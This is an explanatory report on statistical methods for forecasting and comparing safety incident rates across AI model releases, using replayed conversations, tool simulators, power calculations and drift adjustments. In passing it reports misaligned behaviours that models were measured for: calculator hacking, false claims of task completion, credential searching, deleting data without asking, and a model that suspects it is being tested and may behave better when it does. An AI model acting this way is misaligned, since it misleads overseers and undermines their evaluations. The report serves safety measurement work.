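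For sexual content, the replayed rate was too high for GPT-5.2 and too low for GPT-5.4, so the biases did not cancel, and dividing one rate by the other made the estimate worse. Across the nine disallowed-content categories that have difficult-prompt tests, the two-replay estimate was closer to the actual change in production in four, further from it in three and about equally close in two. The change in production is an imperfect benchmark because it also includes changes in what users asked, which a comparison on fixed prefixes excludes by design. Even so, a developer should not assume that the bias cancels. It can check by comparing each model's replayed rate with that model's own production rate and seeing whether the two are off by a similar factor.

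### What a replayed reply leaves out

A replay ends after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. If a new model leads people into longer, riskier conversations, as in the earlier example, the replayed rate will not include incidents from the later turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

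Tests with simulated users can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card, or safety testing report, for the August 2026 update to the models in ChatGPT. It has no replay forecast, but it describes a test in which a model played difficult users over many turns. The share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on this subject when it tried the new model online. The results do not contradict each other, because the simulated users were adversarial by design, but the simulated test would have been a poor forecast of the online result.

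The old model's replies in a prefix can also influence the candidate. If the old model has already agreed to write a violent story, the candidate may continue it, even if it would have declined at the start. An earlier refusal can likewise lead the candidate to refuse a request it would otherwise have accepted. The comparison of 5.4 → 5.4 with 5.4 → 5.2 includes both this effect and any change in what users ask, and the two rates alone cannot separate them. A developer can learn more by analysing first messages separately, since no model has written anything before them, but this analysis will miss incidents that develop over a long conversation.

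Preparing the logs also changes them. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that this step caused false alarms in the fabricated-facts category and may have affected the two models differently. If it did affect them differently, comparing the two replays would not remove the error.

The GPT-5.5 forecasts leave out filters and other safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects the rates of harmful replies in production to be lower than forecast. Leaving these safeguards out is the right choice for comparing two models on equal terms. A developer that wants the rate for the whole service also has to run the replayed replies through the current filters.

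### Replaying conversations that use tools

Tools are the hardest part of the live product to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and call outside services hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of those systems at that moment. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems isn't a good solution, because the model could do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

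Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the tool calls. They tested this tool simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They drew these from the part of the traffic for which they could recover the complete state of the code. The simulator had four aids:

- The original record of the task, so that an identical call gets an identical result and a temporary network failure can happen again.
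- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands that need nothing from outside.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model two versions of the same final turn, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that cannot tell them apart will pick the replayed version half the time. The judge picked the replayed version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them.

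A win rate near 50% shows only that this judge could not find the difference. The researchers had also tuned the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so the win rate may be lower with a judge that was not part of the tuning. Comparing the replay's incident rates with known rates is a more direct check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This supports using the simulator for ordinary misbehaviour, but it gives little evidence about the rarest and most serious incidents, which would hardly appear in a sample this size.

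The original record helps the simulator most when the new model does roughly what the old one did. When the new model takes a different route, the record contains fewer of the results it needs, and the simulator must invent more of them. The simulation is therefore likely to be weakest for unfamiliar behaviour, which is what a safety team most wants to see.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published replay forecasts in its system cards since GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it used GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic and forecast harassment in 0.056% of turns. OpenAI called the method experimental and noted that GPT-5.4's replayed rates differed from its production rates, sometimes by a wide margin.

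OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares replays in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, both answered prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, with two changes that looked larger than chance. Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad replies on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the misaligned behaviours, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task, and the replay contained no calculator hacking. That zero is weaker evidence than it would be for other categories, because the earlier forecast for calculator hacking failed badly.

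The card also reports how closely GPT-5.5's replay matched its production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for that.

Forecasts from different cards are not comparable. The July card puts harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000 turns, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI replayed the two models side by side, their harassment rates did not differ significantly. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the substantial changes OpenAI made to its pipeline between the cards. Those changes also prevented OpenAI from checking the April forecast against GPT-5.5's actual rates.

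Each of these cards also covers replays of coding tasks from inside OpenAI, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). A grading model rated each final turn for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Models compared | Source of the prefixes | Severity 3 or higher | Replayed version judged real |
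|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 and an unfinished GPT-5.5 | 0.01% for both | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 and an unfinished GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher for GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Several models | 0.063% and 0.135% | 42.6% |

The figures in different rows are hard to compare because OpenAI changed the severity scale and the judge. The lower win rates in the last two rows may mean that the simulator got worse or that GPT-5.6 Sol is a better judge than GPT-5.4.

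The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol has some support from real use. OpenAI reports that it monitored its employees' work with the model and found an increase in severity 3 actions similar in size to the one in the replay.

The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of the matched design. Both models finished the same 54,218 tasks, and the grader rated 34 of Astra's final turns 3 or higher, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. However, the grader flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In a later replay of 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, had 42 ratings of 3 or higher and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66.

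Astra also mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay overstates the improvement. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a possible test, the reduction was 57%.

This is reassuring, but whether a model voices suspicion is part of its behaviour, so selecting tasks this way resembles matching on conversation length. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% a better guide to realism than the gap between 9.6% and 0.76%, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate on the same tasks suggests that much of the gap is specific to Astra.

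### Running the old model on the new traffic

All the forecasts for ChatGPT estimate R(new, before). After the release, a developer can instead have the old model answer the requests that the new one received, which OpenAI writes as old → new. This estimates the counterfactual rate R(old, after), which the safety team in the invented case was missing.

The developer should again compare two replays. Suppose that the new model's production rate is 37 per 100,000 turns. On a sample of the same traffic, its replayed rate is 30 and the old model's is 36. Setting the old model's 36 beside the production rate of 37 would suggest that the models are equally safe. But the new model's own replay shows that the environment misses some incidents. If it misses the same share for both models, then

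estimated R(old, after) = 37 × (36 ÷ 30) = 44.4

The old model would have produced about 44 incidents per 100,000 turns on this traffic, about 7 more than the new model. The new model is therefore safer, and bringing the old one back would be a mistake.

Replay can also fill gaps left by matching and weighting. A developer with a working copy of the old model can run it on requests that have no counterpart in the old records and measure its rate on them, instead of assuming a range. The developer still has to decide whether to give the old model the tools it lacked when it was deployed.

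Earlier turns can now bias the comparison in the other direction, against the old model. The new model wrote the assistant's side of these prefixes, so the old model has to continue conversations it didn't write. It may follow a dangerous path that the new model began, even if it would never have started down that path itself. Replaying first messages separately is again a useful check.

Williams and colleagues had newer models answer prefixes from older deployments or from the newer models' own deployments, so they did not run this comparison. The closest published cases are the coding replays in the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Some of the prefixes in these replays came from employees' use of an unfinished version of the new model, and the old model answered those too. But OpenAI ran the replays before release and reports combined results for old and new prefixes, so the results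 do not show the old model's rate on the traffic the new model later received from the public.

A company that already runs such forecasts would have little extra work to do. It has the graders and the replay environment, so it would only need to keep the old model available for a few weeks after the swap and draw a fresh sample of prefixes.

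## How many cases it takes to detect a change in a rare incident

The sample size needed to detect a change depends mainly on how many incidents the sample will contain. A million replies are plenty for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies, but almost useless for one that occurs once in a million. A comparison can report a change when there is none, which is called a type 1 error, or it can miss a real change. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a type 1 error and aim for 80% power, so they expect to miss one in five real changes of the size they planned for.

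### The formula for two rates

Suppose each group contains n turns, and the true incident rates are r₀ for the old model and r₁ for the new one. If incidents occur independently, the number in each group follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. An estimated rate then has variance r ÷ n, and the difference between the two estimated rates has this standard error:

√((r₀ + r₁) ÷ n)

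A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Setting r₁ − r₀ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* attributes the same formula to Smith and Morrow, with person-years in place of turns.

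For a doubling from 1 to 2 incidents per 100,000 turns, n is about 2.4 million turns per group. For a doubling from 100 to 200 per 100,000, it is only about 24,000. In both cases the developer expects about 24 incidents in the old group and 47 in the new one, and detecting a doubling takes about that many whatever the starting rate.

| New rate ÷ old rate | Old incidents needed | Turns per group if the old rate is 1 per 100,000 | Turns per group if the old rate is 100 per 100,000 |
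|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 785,000 | 7,850 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.4 million | 24,000 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 7.9 million | 79,000 |
| 1.25 | 283 | 28 million | 283,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 165 million | 1.65 million |

In the invented case, detecting a rise from 19 to 37 per 100,000 takes about 136,000 turns per group. Detecting a 25% rise from the same starting rate takes about 1.5 million. These figures apply if the developer fixes the sample size in advance and tests once, rather than repeatedly as data come in.

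Tests on difficult conversations need far fewer cases because the outcome is common. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares models with and without an added safety layer, using only conversations that contain a risk. It calculated that 197 such conversations per model would be enough to detect a small-to-moderate change in how often the reply escalated properly.

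### When there are no incidents

A sample with no incidents still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator who finds no incidents can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 turns without an incident.

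OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports two counts of zero. In an experiment by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The rule of three puts the rate with the explanation below 15 per 100,000, compared with 170 in the baseline runs, so the explanation clearly made a difference. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, neither model's run produced a flag at severity 4, the highest level. If the monitor would have caught every case, that rules out rates above about 5.5 per 100,000 for each model.

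Some decisions call for more than 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the number of tests needed from how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Its example is a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. To approve the release, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would fail 1% of the time. If an unsafe model would fail once in 10,000 times, the regulator needs 92,097.

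### An old record that cannot grow

A developer can grade more of the old model's stored conversations until it runs out of them, but a retired model will not produce any more. Collecting more data from the new model helps only up to a point. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* gives a version of the formula that uses the logarithm of the ratio between two rates. For 80% power and a 5% test, it becomes

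log(smallest detectable ratio) = 2.80 × √(1 ÷ old incidents + 1 ÷ new incidents)

where the logarithm is natural and the incidents are expected numbers. As the new sample grows, the second fraction approaches zero but the first stays the same. With 10 old incidents and equal amounts of traffic, the smallest detectable ratio is about 2.8. Ten times as much new traffic lowers it to 2.5. Even with unlimited new traffic it is e^(2.80 ÷ √10), or about 2.4. A smaller increase may still turn out to be statistically significant, but the developer can't count on it. If the true ratio is 1.9, the chance is only about even.

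This limit applies to some of the production rates from the GPT-5 releases. Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If each conversation counts as one turn, GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 corresponds to 10 incidents. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio between two rates is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1 ÷ old incidents + 1 ÷ new incidents))

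The table applies this to five categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2 incidents | GPT-5.4 incidents | GPT-5.4's rate ÷ GPT-5.2's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 36 | 273 | 2.2 | 1.55 to 3.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 14 | 86 | 1.7 | 0.98 to 3.0 |
| Harassment | 112 | 444 | 1.13 | 0.92 to 1.39 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 50 | 111 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.89 |

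Chance can't easily explain the rise in hate or the fall in violent wrongdoing. The self-harm rate fell by about a quarter, but the interval includes a fall of nearly two thirds and a rise of half. Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from GPT-5.2's smaller sample, which accounts for 88% of the variance in the hate comparison on the logarithmic scale.

The incident counts are approximate. GPT-5's published extremism rate is 0.1 per 100,000, which would be a fifth of an incident in 200,000 turns, so at least some rates must be based on more turns than there were sampled conversations. The true intervals for those rates would be narrower. The intervals also account only for chance error, not for differences in traffic.

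### What adjustment and clustering cost

Weighting old cases to resemble new ones makes a small record smaller still. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 old conversations were plain chats, which each got a weight of 2/3, and the other 10 were tool conversations, which each got a weight of 4. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 100² ÷ 200 = 50.

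For rare incidents, applying the formula to the incidents alone is more informative. At the old model's rates of 10 and 100 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 turns contains 18 incidents in plain chat and 20 in tool use. Their weights add up to 92 and the squares of the weights add up to 328, so the 38 incidents give about as much information as 26 unweighted ones. The smallest ratio the developer can detect rises from about 1.6 to 1.7, a modest loss of sensitivity in exchange for removing a large bias.

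Weighting loses much more power when a few weights are extreme. If 37 incidents have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the 38 incidents carry less information than two equally weighted incidents. Matching also loses power, because it discards cases. If matching uses only 6 of 10 old incidents, the smallest detectable ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.1, however much new traffic there is.

All of these calculations assume that incidents are independent, but one user may cause several. If the sample contains m turns from each user, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

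design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the developer needs nearly twice as many turns. If each offending user were responsible for three of the hate incidents in the table, the interval for the ratio would widen from 1.55–3.1 to 1.2–4.0.

A small random sample from a very large service rarely includes the same user twice, so clustering matters most when a developer grades all its traffic or has few users. In those cases, the developer can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single turns. Keeping only one turn per user removes the dependence between turns, but it gives occasional users as much weight as heavy users, so it measures a different rate.

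### How pairing restores power

Replaying the same prefixes through both models can recover some of the lost power. Suppose both models answer a million prefixes, and the old model produces 100 incidents and the new one 130. If the developer ignores the pairing, the test statistic is

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(130 + 100) = 1.98

which barely passes the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. McNemar's test uses the pairs instead. It leaves out every prefix on which the models had the same result and compares the numbers on which only one of them produced an incident:

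z = (new model only − old model only) ÷ √(new model only + old model only)

The result depends on how many prefixes led to incidents with both models.

| Incidents on the same prefixes | Old model only | New model only | z | Prefixes needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 3.6 | 0.6 million |
| 10 | 90 | 120 | 2.1 | 1.8 million |
| Pairing ignored | – | – | 1.98 | 2.0 million |

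Pairing cuts the required sample by more than two thirds when the models share 80 incidents, but it hardly helps when they share 10. The models will probably share few incidents if failures depend mostly on randomness in text generation. For example, if all the incidents came from 1,000 risky prefixes, on which the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 13%, the models would share only about 13. Generating several replies to each risky prefix would then help more than pairing single replies, as long as the analysis treats replies to the same prefix as a cluster.

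With small numbers, evaluators use an exact version of McNemar's test. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods attempt the same 20 problems. One method alone is right on 8 problems, and the other alone is right on 1. The exact test excludes the other 11 problems and calculates the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, which is 3.9%.

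The same principle reduces the number of labels needed to compare classifiers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) judges an update by the cases where the old and new models give different outputs, since the other cases cannot change the difference in accuracy. But the disagreement rate alone is a poor measure of harm. Among updates that the researchers deliberately damaged, the net loss of accuracy ranged from about a tenth of the disagreement rate to more than nine tenths. Two written replies almost always differ in wording, so a developer comparing chat models still has to grade nearly every pair.

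In the paired replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags at severity 3 or higher and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. OpenAI reports neither a significance test nor the number of tasks on which both models were flagged. If both models were never flagged on the same task, the z-score for the difference is 39 ÷ √107 = 3.8 in Astra's favour. Any overlap makes it larger, up to 6.2 if all 34 of Astra's flags were on tasks where Sol was also flagged. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the flagged tasks came from a few employees or projects.

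### Tests in two system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test to compare the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts. The test suits this design because both models answered the same prompts. There were statistically significant declines for gore and sexual content. In the other categories, the card calls the models "comparable", which it defines as not statistically significantly different.

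The card counts GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable on hate, although the failure rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. That rise is larger than the statistically significant one for sexual content, from 14.3% to 19.4%. The hate set must therefore have contained fewer prompts, or more prompts on which the two models' results differed. The card also counts the models as comparable on extremism, where GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 5.7% of the time.

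For the ChatGPT replays in the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two models' replies as separate samples. The card does not say whether both models answered the same prefixes. If they did, OpenAI left the pairing out of its analysis and probably missed some real changes as a result.

OpenAI also used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, which makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20 independent categories had really changed, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag two on average, and at least one 88% of the time. Fisher's test has a lower false-alarm rate when there are few incidents. OpenAI found four significant changes across its disallowed-content and misalignment categories, including a 10% fall in how often the model concealed uncertainty. One or two of the four could easily be due to chance.

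A lenient test is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, because missing a real increase in harm is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. A developer that wants to claim a change is real should use a stricter significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so 20 tests at an overall level of 0.1 would each require a p-value below 0.005.

### Borrowing from older releases

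When the previous model's record is too short, a developer can add data from the models before it. Bayesian methods let the analyst decide how much those data should count. A power prior multiplies the evidence from older releases by a number a between 0 and 1. For incident rates, and with little other prior information, the estimate is approximately

old rate = (old incidents + a × earlier incidents) ÷ (old turns + a × earlier turns)

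Self-harm is a favourable case for historical controls because the earlier models had similar rates. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0 incidents per 100,000 turns, or about 32 incidents in 600,000 turns combined. Counting all three models at full weight (a = 1) lowers the smallest detectable ratio from 2.4 to about 1.6. Counting GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at half weight lowers it to about 1.8 instead.

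Borrowing data from other models can mislead when the models' rates differ. The hate rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000, which average 22.4. If the analyst uses this average in place of GPT-5.2's own rate, GPT-5.4's ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.7, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.1. This interval is much narrower than the original but excludes the original ratio of 2.2. Using the average reduces the variance but introduces a bias that the interval does not account for.

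A robust meta-analytic prior offers some protection. The analyst estimates how much the rate varies between releases and uses this to predict the old model's rate, then mixes the prediction with a vague prior that allows for almost any rate. The vague prior gets perhaps 20% of the weight. If the old model's own data conflict with the prediction, the vague prior gains weight and the analysis borrows less from other releases.

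But three earlier releases give only a rough idea of how much the rate varies, and a model with 10 incidents can differ considerably from its predecessors before the difference is clear. Borrowing also cannot correct for changes in traffic since the old models were in use. A cautious developer would first report the result without borrowing, then show how it changes as *a* increases.

### "Not significant" and "no worse"

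A result may not be statistically significant because there is too little data. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes releasing a model because no regression is significant from showing that the model is not meaningfully worse. Under the first rule, a developer can pass more easily by running a smaller test.

Suppose the hate set had contained 100 prompts, and that the old model had failed on 10 and the new one on 17. If only the old model failed on 4 prompts and only the new one on 11, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.12, which is not significant. But the approximate 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of half a percentage point to a rise of more than 14 points, so the failure rate could have more than doubled.

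In a non-inferiority test, the developer must show that any increase is small. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest increase it would accept. The developer concludes that the new model is no worse, within that margin, only if the whole 95% interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 1.25, the self-harm comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 fails because the interval reaches 1.5, even though the observed rate fell.

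The choice of margin is a judgement about how much added harm is acceptable. *Online-Mediated HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Care and Reduced Monitoring Frequency*, a trial protocol, uses a margin of 1.8 for the ratio between two rates of unprotected sex acts. GPT-5.4's self-harm result would pass with that margin, but few safety teams would want to describe an 80% increase in bad replies about suicide as "no worse".

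Testing against a tight margin takes a lot of data. If two models are equally safe, showing with 80% power that the ratio of their incident rates is below 1.25 takes about 315 incidents in each group. At 5 incidents per 100,000 turns, that is 6.3 million turns per group. With only 10 incidents in the old data, the developer could not reliably meet any margin below 2.4, even with unlimited new traffic.

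A developer that calls a model safe only if it passes in every category does not need to correct for the number of tests, because a model that is truly worse in one category must still pass that category's test. But good models will often fail, since a model with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing all of them. *Certifying Model Upgrades* proposes keeping the existing model whenever the evidence is insufficient, which is possible only if the developer can still run it. With small samples, this rule would block many harmless updates.

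### Failures too rare for a random sample

A large random sample can still miss rare, serious failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Generating more replies to each prompt may not help much. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a prompt may produce an unsafe reply only about once in a million attempts, so generating 10 replies per prompt would usually miss it.

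Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer samples risky conversations more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that incidents occur once per 100,000 turns overall, and that a classifier that needs little compute marks 1% of traffic as risky. If this 1% contains 90% of the incidents, its rate is 90 per 100,000 turns, compared with about 0.1 in the rest. A random sample of 1 million turns would contain about 10 incidents, and the standard error would be 32% of the rate.

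If the developer instead takes half the sample from each part, it expects about 450 incidents from the risky traffic. It then combines the two rates according to their real shares:

overall rate = 0.01 × rate in risky traffic + 0.99 × rate in other traffic

The standard error falls to about 15% of the rate, the same as from a random sample more than four times as large. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other traffic, where the developer expects to find an average of only 0.5 incidents. Taking only a quarter of the sample from the risky part would reduce the standard error to 13%.

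The gain from stratified sampling depends on the classifier. If a new kind of failure occurs mostly in conversations that the classifier labels safe, the stratified sample contains fewer of these failures than a random sample of the same size.

Developers can also make failures more common, measure how often they occur, and extrapolate to settings where they are much rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this with batches of about 500 to 1,000 runs, and its estimates become less certain the further it extrapolates. As a check, the researchers counted failures directly for one version of a model and found 8 in 100,000 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that count is about 3.5 to 15.8, so even the direct count leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than four.

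Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour requires a different calculation, because auditors may not recognize a pattern from one example. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that 10 occurrences in about 700,000 turns would be enough, or 1.4 per 100,000. But a behaviour with that true rate would appear fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples of that size.

The study also allowed for up to 10 new kinds of misbehaviour, with at most a 5% chance of missing any above the detection threshold. That leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A behaviour must have an expected count of 20 for the probability of fewer than 10 occurrences to be that low, so the detection threshold is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

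The threshold depends heavily on how many examples we assume the audit needs to recognize a new pattern. If it needed 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 10 per 100,000. Calculator hacking, at its GPT-5.4 rate of 35.2 per 100,000, would be far above either threshold, so its detection is little evidence that the audit would notice a pattern with only 10 occurrences.

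## Changes in users and usage over time

A larger sample reduces chance error but not the error caused by drift. Drift is change over time in the users, their requests or the model's surroundings, excluding changes caused by the model swap. It is a major reason why the old model's recorded rate can differ from the counterfactual rate, R(old, after). An analyst can correct for some drift by reweighting old cases on recorded covariates, but must first work out what has changed and whether the logs record it.

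### Who uses the assistant and what they ask

The way people use an AI product can change substantially within a year. In OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%, while total volume grew nearly sixfold. Requests for help with writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in about a year, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Among active users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch to 48% by June 2025.

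A shift of 20 percentage points in a year averages less than two points a month, so it affects a comparison between adjacent months much less than a comparison with a year-old reference model.

The mix of requests can change because new people arrive or because existing users change their habits, and the evidence conflicts on which matters more. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work use mainly to changes within cohorts, meaning groups of people who signed up at about the same time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that changes in the use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 came mainly from new users, who differed from earlier ones. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%, but the roughly 12,000 individual users they followed changed only about a third as much as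 the population did. *Working with AI* (2025) also suggests that a changing pool of users explains why Copilot's tasks became more varied over nine months.

Part of the disagreement may come from the unit of analysis. A cohort's mix of messages can shift even if no one starts using the assistant for a new kind of task, for example if members who use it for personal matters start sending more messages than those who use it for work.

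If new users cause the drift, a developer can remove much of it by comparing only accounts that were active in both periods. This leaves out the new users, who may cause a large share of the incidents, and it does not correct for changes among existing users.

Usage also changes differently between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The split between work and other uses barely changed in three of these countries after mid-2024, but in Brazil it went from almost even in early 2023 to about 80% non-work. An analyst who adjusted only for each country's share of traffic would miss the change within Brazil.

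### Seasons, news and new features

About 10% of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching, so usage probably changes with school holidays. An election or a natural disaster can bring a burst of requests on one subject for a week or two. If a developer swaps models at the end of a school term, a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the holidays from that of the new model.

New features can have a lasting effect on traffic. After OpenAI added new image-generation abilities to ChatGPT, the share of messages involving images and other media jumped in April 2025. The spike faded, but the share stayed above its earlier level and ended the year at just over 7%, up from 2%.

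New products can also draw requests away from a chatbot. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents and other tools that use the models through the API. A chatbot's rate of coding incidents could then fall even if the company's models cause as many as before.

### Which conversations reach the logs

Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the causes of drift because an update can change which conversations a developer may analyse. Their sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A change in who opts out can shift the measured rate even if the model and the requests stay the same. Suppose 20% of traffic comes from users with 55 incidents per 100,000 turns and the rest from users with 10, for an overall rate of 19. If half of the riskier group opts out after a new privacy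 notice, the logged rate falls to 15.

The logs can also start to include users they previously left out. ChatGPT became available without an account in April 2024, but messages from logged-out users appear in OpenAI's research data only from March 2025. Chatterji and colleagues excluded these messages from the whole series to keep it consistent.

Excluding deleted conversations and banned accounts is reasonable in a study of ordinary use but could bias a comparison of incident rates. If an analyst extracts both periods' records on the same day, users have had longer to delete the older conversations, and the company has had longer to ban the accounts behind them. The older records will probably have lost more of their worst cases, which makes the new model look worse by comparison. A developer can avoid this by sampling every conversation at the same age, for example seven days after it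 ended.

Short retention periods can force a study to rely on a sample whose makeup may change over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so *Who's in Charge?* traced trends from late 2024 to late 2025 using over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Signs of vulnerability among these users increased substantially. The researchers could not tell whether people's lives had become harder (which they consider unlikely), whether users had become more willing to disclose their problems, or whether different people were giving ratings. A better model could cause this last change, because fewer users would complain about basic mistakes and conversations about personal crises would make up a larger share of the rated sample.

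### Users who adapt to the new model

People also change how they use an assistant as they learn what a new model can do. They may give it longer jobs, check its work less carefully or confide in it more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants discussed more varied topics over time, with a marked rise in variety after the release of GPT-4o, and increasingly brought up health and mental health. Chatterji and colleagues found that usage grew within every cohort, which they attribute both to better models and to users gradually discovering what existing models could do. The growth due to better models is an effect of releasing them, but users could have kept discovering uses for existing models without a new release.

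As with conversation length, an analyst should therefore not automatically adjust for these changes. Suppose that both models produce 200 incidents per 100,000 turns on emotional topics and 10 on everything else. If the new model's warmer manner raises emotional topics from 5% to 10% of traffic, the service's rate rises from 19.5 to 29 incidents per 100,000 turns, but standardizing the old model's rate to the new mix also gives 29. The models are equally safe on the same requests, yet the release raised the service's rate by nearly half. A developer should report both the adjusted and the unadjusted change, and say how much of the change in mix it attributes to the model.

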